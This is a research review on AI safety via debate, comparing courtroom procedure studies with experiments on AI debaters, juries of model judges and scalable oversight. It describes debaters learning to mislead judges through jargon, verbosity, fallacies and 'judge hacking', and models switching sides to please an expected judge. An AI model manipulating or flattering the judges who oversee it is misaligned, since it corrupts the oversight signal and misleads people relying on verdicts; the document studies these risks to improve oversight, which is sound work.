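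A debate can mislead the judge even when the facts are independent. If two facts each triple the odds of yes and five facts each halve them, the full evidence favours no by 32 to 9. But if each side has time to present only two facts, the judge will favour yes by 9 to 4, because the evidence for no is spread across weaker facts and three of them go unpresented.

As a simple check, Kovařík and Carey suggest repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes much, the debate probably isn't a reliable way to find the truth. The check can't catch every failure, since the example with five weak facts gives the same result in either order.

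### Which real questions have suitable parts

A company's accounts suit recursive debate well. Each total breaks down into smaller totals and finally into receipts, and a debater with access to the books can find the faulty branch by checking the sums. Questions about what a program did on a given input are similar, provided that the debaters can run it. Stability matters little in these cases because the honest debater can locate the error, so debate can handle even a very long calculation.

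If nobody can locate the error in an argument, its conclusion needs support from overlapping evidence. Such evidence can be available on whether most trials of a drug found a benefit, or on whether a car was speeding when several witnesses, a camera and the skid marks all suggest it was. The margin matters as much as the subject. Miscounting one study could overturn a majority of 151 out of 300 but not a majority of 200, so relying on overlapping evidence is least useful in the closest cases.

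An argument in which every part has to be true can still be stable if it is short. If a criminal charge has four elements and the prosecution must establish all of them, ρ is 4, the same as for the two-thirds majority. Long mathematical proofs and claims that a large program contains no security hole are much less suitable, because a single error anywhere invalidates the proof or the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts in Lean and using debate for the rest. For software, they suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

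Fuller's polycentric questions don't divide into separate parts, so the judge can't settle one part and stop. Expert intuition causes a different difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A doctor who recognises a rare disease after seeing thousands of patients may be right, but if she has to argue for the diagnosis afterwards, her argument may rest on steps that neither she nor her opponent knows how to check.

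## What the judge already believes, and how the argument is worded

Even when a debate narrows a dispute to a claim the judge can check, the judge may get it wrong because the true answer clashes with something they already believe, or because the false one sounds better. Fuller thought a contest between two advocates would protect judges from their first impressions. Several experiments have tested this on people who began with a mistaken or one-sided view and, more recently, on AI models.

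### An expectation of guilt

Thibaut, Walker and Lind reported the best-known test in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). College students had to decide whether a man had acted lawfully when he used force against someone who assaulted him in a tavern. To make half of the students expect guilt, the experimenters first read them a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful acts. Every student then heard the same 50 facts about the tavern case, 25 on each side. Some heard them all from one person, while others heard the damaging facts from a prosecutor and the helpful ones from a defence lawyer.

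Students who had been led to expect guilt convicted significantly more often when one person presented everything. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the facts that pointed to guilt. Among students who had not been led to expect guilt, the number of presenters made no significant difference.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect an advocate to be one-sided and discount what they hear, but assume that a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. This would explain the result partway through, because someone who hears 25 damaging facts from a prosecutor knows that a defence is coming, while someone who hears them from a neutral person may take them as confirmation.

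Damaska accepted the result but thought it applied more narrowly than it seemed to. The students didn't have to decide whether any fact was true, so the presentations resembled closing speeches, which both sides also make in continental courts. The facts were also exactly balanced, and he compared the students to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks until something pushes it. A small influence may matter much less when the evidence favors one side. He suspected that even with balanced facts, the difference might have disappeared if the students had needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

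He proposed a better test, in which witnesses would watch a film of a crime and then testify either to a judge who questioned them or to a passive judge who listened to two opposing lawyers. Since the film would show what really happened, the experimenters could count each judge's mistakes. Some judges would begin with a false expectation, so the test would directly measure whether hearing opposing lawyers corrects it.

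An AI developer faces a similar choice between asking one model to set out both sides and asking two models to argue. The AI experiments on prior beliefs compare debate with consultancy, not with one model setting out both sides.

### Knowing that half the argument is missing

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) studied how hearing only one side affects people with no stake in the dispute. In one of their cases, a union representative refused to stop talking to employees on the floor of a drugstore, and the manager had him arrested. The union's contract let the store restrict such conversations to a back room, but nobody had enforced that rule before. Participants read this background and then the arguments of one side or both, and predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff.

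Across six cases, people who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. The one-sided groups differed even though it should have been easy to allow for the missing side. The instructions repeatedly reminded participants that the jurors had read more than they had, the arguments contained no new facts, and anyone could have guessed most of them from the background. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the difference between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five.

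Participants who heard only one side were also more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked for a range that participants were 90% sure contained the real vote, and those who had heard one side gave narrower ranges than those who had heard both. Their predictions were no more accurate, and in some conditions were less accurate. A single coherent story apparently feels more certain than two conflicting ones. The bias was strongest when both sides had persuasive arguments, which is when the missing side matters most.

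In the last experiment, half the participants first rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be. This reduced the difference between the one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker, so the main problem seems to have been that people didn't consider the other side's arguments unless asked. Anyone who has to rely on a single AI adviser could easily ask themselves the same question.

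The experiment suggests that consultancy is risky because a judge may know that a consultant is partisan and still allow too little for what an opponent would have said. It doesn't show that hearing both sides brings people closer to the truth, since the participants were predicting votes.

### Beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an initial answer, questioned either two opposed GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, then answered again. The models could cite reference sources. The researchers ran 448 sessions with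 debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven percentage points more accurate. Consultancy made sceptics more accurate too, but it made mainstream judges less accurate. This explains almost all of the difference between the groups in debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that difference as a greater benefit to mainstream judges. The 4.7-point lead could also be chance.

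Consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the mainstream judges more often than the sceptics. Among judges who began with the right answer, about 60% of the mainstream group gave it up, compared with 39% of the sceptics. People with broadly correct views may not know the evidence for them, and may have little to say when an apparent expert disagrees.

Debate did not clearly correct more wrong answers than consultancy. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, a third changed it after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance. Among those less than 40% confident, 62% changed it after a debate and 54% after consultancy. Debate's clearest advantage was that fewer judges abandoned right answers. Of the confident judges who started out right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after consultancy.

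### When most judges start out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes these aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. They tested 507 people in five versions of the experiment. In the main version, each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

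Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but it took judges from somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random the second time would have gained almost nine of the sixteen points on average. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less to gain in this way.

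In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate. If this result is reliable, readers learned something about supersonic aircraft rather than just memorising the winning answer. But the improvement over judges' prior beliefs was not statistically significant.

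Judges in the debate and group-discussion versions were right about 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 afterward. A developer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though this would leave many questions unsettled.

### Why models did not benefit in the same way

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with much less consistent results. When the models judged without instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

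The researchers then told the judges to adopt a true or false general belief, so that they would imitate people with different opinions. When the belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain from hearing them again, while most people had never heard them. The models with false beliefs had been instructed to hold them. The explanation agrees with the experiments on hidden stories, in which AI judges gained a great deal from debate because they couldn't have known the plot.

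The explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.2, which improved despite starting at 85%, and a lack of new information can't explain why Gemma lost 25 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to gain much, and the small models too weak to follow them. But they did not vary the gap deliberately, and the people they tested, who were presumably furthest from the debaters in expertise, did benefit.

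The instructions may also have confused the models. Each judge had to answer authentically from an assigned point of view but change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument. Rahman and colleagues got better results from a similar method. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after a debate when it imitated particular participants and the debaters were told whom it was imitating. Without a role, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

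These judges are much weaker than the best current models, and the questions required knowledge more than long reasoning. Outside experts did not check the statements. The results are a good reason to test an AI judge before relying on it, but they don't show that AI judges in general learn less from debate than people do.

### The same case in more persuasive words

In these experiments, the debaters argued in the model's default style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one side uses devices designed to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each described the events, made its accusation and answered its opponent, and neither could invent facts.

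The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways:

- Anchoring moved chosen information to a place where it would colour the rest of the argument.
- Fallacies added faulty reasoning, such as claiming that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon replaced plain words with technical or legal-sounding ones.
- Verbosity made the argument longer.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for being right. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only a fraction of the participants saw each device, so none of these estimates was statistically significant alone, and the experiment doesn't show which device shifts verdicts most.

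The longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason, so some of that effect may have been a reasonable response to a slightly better case rather than a bias toward length.

The devices can help either side. Suppose judges identify the culprit in 55% of plain debates, and a device raises its user's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. Judges would be right about 64% of the time if only the honest debater used it, and about 46% of the time, worse than a coin toss, if only the dishonest debater did. If both used it, the effects might cancel, but the debates would be harder to read.

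The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and moved none away from it. This selection probably makes the effect larger than that of an ordinary attempt at rhetoric. But training also selects for success, over many thousands of debates, so the selected debates may better show what to expect from a trained debater than unselected ones would. Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use and did not test whether models learn them unprompted. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues, however, learned without prompting to win with longer and longer objections.

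Only 88 participants correctly identified the slanted side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were asked which side was slanted after giving their verdict, so some may have named a side because they had already rejected it. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but it may be that better judges look for it anyway.

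### Speaking first and speaking last

In the experiment by Thibaut and colleagues, the side that spoke last gained an advantage. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, reports the same effect in later work. In one experiment, the effect appeared only when people revised their opinion after each new piece of evidence, perhaps because the newest piece then gets most of their attention.

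The last word is not always an advantage, however. In a criminal trial, the defence traditionally speaks last, so the prosecutor can name a sentence first. That number can act as an anchor, a starting point from which later estimates don't move far enough, and the defence may use its last turn to argue about it.

Liu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the debates in both cases. But each story kept the same speaking order, and there were only four stories, so the first speakers may have had the stronger cases. Carro and colleagues, in contrast, cite earlier evidence that judges favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. They had both debaters write at the same time and showed each debate in both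 orders.

Because the direction of the effect varies, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from one side's score. Showing the debate to different judges in opposite orders is safer. If the verdict depends on the order, the developer shouldn't use it as a training reward.

### Errors that average out and errors a debater can learn

Judges make both random and systematic errors, and adding more judges reduces only the random ones. Random errors come from things like tiredness or a misread line, and differ from one judge to the next. Systematic errors affect most judges in the same way, as when a confident tone makes a false answer more convincing.

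Condorcet's jury theorem describes when a majority of judges is more accurate than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on a question with two answers, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority vote among three judges is right 65% of the time, among seven 71%, and among 25 about 85%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, and a vote among 25 is right only about 15% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and shared biases can also weaken or reverse the majority's advantage.

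Training makes the second case more likely, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn which arguments mislead judges. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on most claims but only 40% of the time when an argument uses impressive jargon. Training could then raise the share of debates containing such jargon from one in ten to all of them.

| Right verdicts (invented figures) | One judge | Majority of 25 similar judges |
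|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | about 92% |
| After training | 40% | about 15% |

A developer who tested the jury only before training would conclude it was better than a single judge. After training it would be much worse, because nearly every majority would make the same mistake. Because of judge hacking, a judge's average accuracy on ordinary debates is a poor guide to how it will perform in training.

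*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to this problem. As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In the invented example, suppose the 25 jurors are split into five equal groups, each with a different weakness. The jargon now affects only five jurors, and the other 20 are still right 90% of the time, so the majority will almost always be right. A debater that has learned only one trick gains almost nothing. If it learns all five and can use them in the same debate, it will win as often as before.

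### Do juries help in practice?

Engel reports an experiment in which panels of judges made fewer errors than single judges, and counting the members' votes was enough to produce this improvement. Discussion gave no further benefit in the case at hand, but it improved the members' later individual decisions.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when they combined the verdicts of people who had read debates. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time. Confidence-weighted voting, in which a more confident judge's vote counts for more, did best at 65.3%. But individual judges were right about 61% of the time before their verdicts were combined, so most of the improvement over their original beliefs came from the debate. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 72 groups, in which case weighting the votes raised the number of correct groups by only two. Group discussion after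 the debate made no difference.

Weighting votes by confidence also creates a new opportunity for judge hacking. The weighting works as long as confident judges are more often right, as they were in these debates. But if a debater learned to make a few jurors very sure of a false answer, those jurors could outvote a larger number of hesitant jurors who were right.

Increasing juries of AI models from three to seven members did not reliably improve their performance with any method of deciding. For juries made of copies of one model, this is partly a result of the design, because the researchers gave most members of half the juries a false belief, and a majority vote preserves whatever the majority believes.

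Discussion can also lead outnumbered judges to abandon correct answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer about 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected themselves. In mixed panels of different models with different personal profiles, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. It isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of profiles helped.

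Different models may still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models on whether answers were right or wrong. The best three-model jury scored 89.61%, and the best single model 89.55%. If each of *K* jurors errs with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between any two jurors' errors, the variance of the share of jurors who err is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] ÷ *K*

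If the jurors' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks steadily as the jury grows. If the correlation is about 0.44, the variance with nine jurors is as large as with two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of correlated errors in panels of language models, describes a loss of this size in its title.

A developer choosing a jury should therefore look at which questions each candidate gets wrong, not just how many, and test the jury against a debater trained to beat it. Carro and colleagues did not run that test. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results show how juries handle ordinary persuasion but not how they would handle a debater trained to exploit their weaknesses.

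Engel describes another safeguard from experiments on courts, which is to have judges write down their reasons before deciding. This reduced bias, but judges who had already decided could use the reasons to justify a biased verdict. An AI debate could require each juror to name the decisive piece of evidence before voting. The jurors' answers would also help a developer notice when many of them had fallen for the same weak argument.

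Juries are least useful on questions where most people share the same mistaken belief. Adding more people with that belief makes the wrong verdict more certain, and the dishonest debater doesn't need a trick to win. The honest debater has to supply a fact that changes most of the jurors' minds. This is more realistic when the jurors haven't heard of something, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, than when they feel sure they know the answer.

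## Questions of value, policy and many linked choices

Some questions have no right answer, so a jury's decision on them can't be judged for accuracy. Whether a town should accept a power line, for example, depends partly on what its residents want and what they owe to people elsewhere who need electricity. Somebody still has to decide such questions, and Irving and colleagues suggested trying debate on them as well as on questions of fact.

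### When Thibaut and Walker preferred a neutral investigator

In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that adversarial procedure was the wrong way to settle a dispute about the truth, as Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* explains. Yet they are best known for experiments that seemed to favour adversarial procedure.

They classified disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a cognitive conflict, everyone benefits from the correct answer, as when two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold. In a conflict of interest, any decision that helps one party hurts the other, as when two heirs claim the same house.

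For cognitive conflicts, Thibaut and Walker recommended an inquisitorial procedure. A single investigator can follow one plan and keep track of the findings more easily, and is less likely to run out of attempts before reaching the answer. Parties who control the evidence may bias it, as the students in the stabbing experiment did when they kept unfavourable facts from the judge.

Thibaut and Walker accepted that risk for conflicts of interest. The parties know their own circumstances better than any judge, and people tend to find a decision fairer when they had some control over how their case was presented. Thibaut and Walker also thought that factual mistakes did less lasting harm in a lawsuit than in science, because a lawsuit's findings usually stop mattering once the court has divided the money, while scientists go on relying on a finding for years.

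They counted nearly all litigation as conflict of interest, including disputes over who committed a crime. But whether the accused was driving the car in Damaska's manslaughter case is a matter of fact, whatever the two sides want the court to decide. The theory recommends adversarial procedure there because the procedure seems fair, not because it is more likely to identify the driver.

A developer who asks whether a program works wants only the right answer. According to this theory, the developer should use a neutral investigator, if a trustworthy one is available, rather than a debate.

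### Disputes that mix fact and judgment

Thibaut and Walker thought that a few important disputes mixed a question of fact with a conflict of interests, and proposed handling these in two stages. In a dispute over a proposed power line, a neutral body would first find out whether the line's electric field harms people. The residents and the electricity company would then argue about whether to build it.

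Mixed disputes are probably much more common than they assumed. Sevier describes a 1959 Michigan case in which Mary Churukian collided with another car while crossing a junction on a misty night. As in Damaska's manslaughter case, the court needed facts, such as her speed, but it also had to decide whether the other car had been an immediate hazard when she set off. One of the judges called that question a matter of human judgment.

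In surveys, Sevier found that the public doesn't treat all legal cases as conflicts of interest either. People thought a murder trial about who did it was much more about truth than justice, and they saw the liability phase of a trial the same way, but they thought the punishment phase was mainly about justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when its procedure suited the type of dispute. This supports matching the procedure to the question, but it doesn't show that doing so makes decisions more accurate, because the public could be wrong about which procedure finds the truth.

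A strict two-stage procedure also keeps questions raised in the second stage from changing the factual inquiry. Damaska describes how judges move back and forth between facts and law, because they need a legal standard to tell which facts matter, and the standard is hard to understand without the facts. If the first stage of the power-line inquiry looks only for cancer, and the residents later say they are worried about losing sleep, the inquiry has answered the wrong question. The second stage needs a way to send new questions back to the first.

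### Two museums and one collection

Some questions are hard to argue about even when everyone agrees on the facts and the aim. Fuller's example is the will of a Mrs Timken, who left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so deciding where one painting goes affects the decisions about the rest.

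Two of the paintings are enough to show how a fair argument about each can produce a bad result. Suppose the museums want to place them where they will do the most good, and agree on these invented values:

| | Renoir alone | Cézanne alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Gallery | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Metropolitan | 8 | 6 | 14 |

If a judge holds a separate hearing on each painting, the Gallery wins both, because it can truthfully say that it would get more from each one than the Metropolitan would. The total value is then 12. Giving the Gallery the Cézanne and the Metropolitan the Renoir is worth 17, so the Metropolitan should get the Renoir even though it lost that hearing.

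The judge might instead take the first decision into account when making the second. If the Renoir comes first, the Gallery wins it and the Cézanne then goes to the Metropolitan, for a total of 16. If the Cézanne comes first, the total is 17. The result depends on the order of the hearings, even though both sides tell the truth. With 20 paintings there are over a million possible divisions, and no sequence of two-sided arguments about single paintings will reliably find the best one.

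Setting wages and prices is harder still. Fuller imagined a court setting the price of aluminium, which would affect demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and in turn the products made from them. A rise of three cents a pound would affect different people from a rise of five, so the court couldn't know whom to hear until it had decided on the price. He compared such problems to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a completely different pattern of tension.

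Courts regularly deal with linked choices, for example when they divide a couple's property after a divorce. Fuller agreed that the difference is one of degree and thought nearly every case had some polycentric element. Suppose a court rules that a railway was negligent because it had no underpass at the crossing where someone was hurt. If the crossing is like all the others on the line, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses at all of them, and blasting accidents might kill more people than the underpasses would save. The workers at risk from the blasting are not in court to answer the injured person's argument for an underpass.

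Courts can partly correct such mistakes by interpreting earlier decisions loosely and revising them as new consequences appear. This takes a series of cases, and somebody has to notice the harm. Fuller thought the only suitable ways to handle mostly polycentric problems were to put a manager in charge or let the parties make a deal. The museums chose to make a deal. A lawyer for one of them told the judge that they were good friends and would work it out.

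AI debate can avoid part of the problem by comparing complete plans. If one debater proposes giving both paintings to the Gallery, the other can propose a division worth 17, and the judge only has to add up the values. The judge can then reject the worse plan without breaking the question into separable parts. This doesn't prove that the other plan is the best, and it works only if the debaters can predict the consequences of each plan, which they probably couldn't do for a court setting the price of aluminium.

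A developer who trains a model on debate verdicts also risks repeating the mistake over the railway crossing. Even if each verdict is sensible, the model may learn a general habit from them that is not. The developer would need to examine that habit as well as the individual answers.

### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a new institution for policy disputes that depend on science. Scientists on opposing sides would argue about the facts before a panel of scientist judges, and elected politicians would make the decision. In *Science Court Experiment* (1977), Kantrowitz stresses that the court would not decide or recommend policy. He was therefore proposing adversarial procedure for questions of scientific fact, the kind of question for which Thibaut and Walker soon advised against it.

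Allan Mazur, a sociologist, proposed a similar plan after studying the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water, where he noticed that the experts talked past each other. Under his plan, the judges could say whether a given amount of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but would have no special authority to say how many cancers were acceptable in exchange for electricity.

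Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that Kantrowitz persuaded President Ford's administration to set up a task force, on which Mazur served. In 1976 it published a plan for an experiment. In Mazur's view, the task force's most important addition was to ask the two sides to list the facts they agreed on before debating the rest. About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic and ended up supporting a trial.

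Other critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from morality and politics, or feared that official verdicts would make unsettled scientific disputes look settled. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed the experiment, but Jimmy Carter then became president and his administration had other priorities. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the National Science Foundation received proposals for tests but did not fund them because the tests were not designed to give statistically significant results.

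The full experiment never took place. Kantrowitz ran a few informal hearings at universities on the chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Mazur refereed the opening stage of a dispute about high-voltage power lines.

### Turning a complaint into a claim that someone can test

*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the power-line dispute in detail. Two of its three writers, Marino and Becker, were the scientists who had warned about the lines, though Mazur refereed independently of them. Four experts who considered the lines safe agreed to comment. The two sides had been giving evidence against each other since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

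Mazur asked for a list of disputed facts with no policy in it. Marino and Becker first wrote that electric and magnetic fields like those from the power lines can cause biological effects in people, that they probably do, and that nobody can show that such effects are harmless. The other side objected that these claims could not be tested, because "biological effects" could mean almost anything and an opponent would have to prove that no effect of any kind exists.

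In the second version, Marino and Becker claimed that people exposed to a specified type of line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people on measures such as growth, blood pressure and reaction time. An opponent could now refute the claim by comparing the two groups. Two of the experts found it specific enough to disagree with. Another still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested specifying the field strength and listing every measure. The exchange also removed one dispute. Marino and Becker had understood one expert to say that such effects were impossible, but the expert didn't believe that.

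Mazur and his co-authors give other examples of claims that look precise but are almost impossible to refute. A critic of supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether there was enough evidence for "probable cause" that exhaust gases would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would satisfy that wording. A debater rewarded for winning has good reason to write claims like this, so the rules should let the opponent challenge the wording before the debate begins.

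Mazur concludes that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, despite philosophers' objections. People could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made residents ill without first agreeing on what to do for them. Mazur had helped propose the court, and it held only a few small trials, but they undermine the claim that such a separation can never work.

They don't show that the facts can be completely free of values. Mazur and colleagues point out that, by a common convention, researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. At 6% they report no significant effect, although the result still suggests one. Where to set the threshold depends on whether it is worse to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm, and the residents and the power company may well disagree about that. A science court should therefore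 report how strong the evidence is, not just whether there is an effect.

Mazur found that opposing experts disagreed about much less than they had thought. Nobody could resolve the few disputes that remained, usually because the data didn't exist. He therefore changed his mind about the judges and suggested replacing the court with a mediator who would help the two sides list what they agreed and disagreed about. In AI debates that force the judge to choose between two answers, the judge can't conclude that a question is unresolved. The 2018 rules allow that conclusion because both debaters may answer that nobody knows.

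Politics was a bigger obstacle than philosophy. Once Mazur had a usable list, the experts who thought the lines were safe refused to debate it. Some worried that a debate would make their critics look credible. In every trial, he saw that the side losing the policy fight was eager to take part and the winning side was reluctant. MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy* records that in December 1977, protesters fighting another power line in Minnesota ran articles in their newsletter calling for a science court. A developer can make an AI model debate, so this obstacle remains only when the debate needs data that only a reluctant company holds.

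### Models that argue about right and wrong

The science court removed value judgments from the argument, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate them in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating in an exam. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

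The researchers first asked four models each question five times. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

Each model then read a description of the judge, written to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model's own answer, and chose which side to defend. A model that thought people should do their duty might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely switched when they read no description. Two of the models switched more often when they expected to face an opponent, and the other two when they expected to argue alone.

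This is a problem for the 2018 design, which lets debaters choose their answers and relies on training to favour the true ones. An opponent can use evidence to defeat a debater who tells the judge what the judge wants to hear on a factual question, but may have no such evidence on a moral one.

The descriptions could affect only the debaters, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

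The models may have won more often when defending their own beliefs because the judge usually shared those beliefs, and sincerity may have made no difference. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own opinion mattered a great deal. Some of the questions were also easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have, so the judge and the debaters may have mostly agreed.

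A comparison of individual arguments fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief, and GPT-5 usually rated those against the belief as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as human lies often are. But if the arguments for a model's own belief won more debates without being better, the judge's opinion may have made the difference. Measuring the judge's beliefs first, then looking only at questions on which it disagreed with the debater, would help separate the two explanations.

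### What to measure when there is no answer key

The study couldn't report accuracy, because nobody has a list of correct answers to moral dilemmas. Where most people agree on an answer, comparing a judge's verdict with theirs would only test how well the judge predicts their opinion. Researchers can still check whether a verdict depends on things that should be irrelevant.

Who argues each side can affect the verdict. If every model defends both sides equally often and the judge responds only to the merits of the two positions, each model should win about half of its debates. GPT-o3 won more than 70% of its debates, so verdicts depended partly on the debater's skill. When debaters took turns, speaking second was a clear advantage in all but one pairing of models.

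Consistency is necessary but proves little, since a judge who ignored the arguments and always voted for its own opinion would be perfectly consistent. A useful debate should be able to change the judge's mind for a reason that the judge can state and that still holds when another debater presents it. A developer could also ask people who hold each view whether the debate represented it fairly. This matters a lot in a real conflict of interest, because Thibaut and Walker's argument for party control relies on the parties' knowledge of their own lives, which a model speaking for them would have to learn from them.

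### The parts of a value question that debate can settle

Debate can settle many of the factual claims within a value question. Residents may oppose a power line because they believe it will make them ill, and a debate can examine the evidence for that. They may also object to the law that lets a company force farmers to sell land. Debate can't settle that objection, although it can establish what the law allows and what the farmers would be paid.

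A debater can also show that someone's principles conflict. If a resident says that no extra risk is acceptable, the opponent can point to a risk of the same size that the resident accepts every day. This shows that the principle needs changing, but it doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable, since the resident might object to risks that others impose.

Some proposals are worse than an alternative in every way that anyone cares about. If a second route for the line costs less, passes fewer houses and takes less farmland, a judge can reject the first without deciding how to weigh money against land. The judge only needs to be sure the list of concerns is complete, and the people affected are best placed to say what is missing.

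If the second route is cheaper but passes more houses, someone has to decide how much it is worth spending to avoid those houses. Debaters can work out the extra cost per house avoided and explain who would pay it. A judge who picks a winner is reporting a preference, and a developer who uses that verdict as a training reward trains the model toward that preference.

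## Where court evidence does not carry over to AI debate

A court has to work with the parties, lawyers and witnesses who turn up, whereas an AI developer builds both debaters, chooses the judge and can run the same debate a thousand times. These differences remove some familiar weaknesses of trials, but also some of the protections that trials depend on.

### Two copies of one model

Two copies of one model that read the same material have the same information, whereas opposing lawyers have different files, contacts and gaps in their knowledge. Any decisive fact in the material is therefore available to both copies. In the experiment by Block and colleagues, adversarial procedure did better than inquisitorial procedure when both sides had the decisive fact. This result should carry over fairly well to debates about a text, a program or a set of accounts that both debaters can see.

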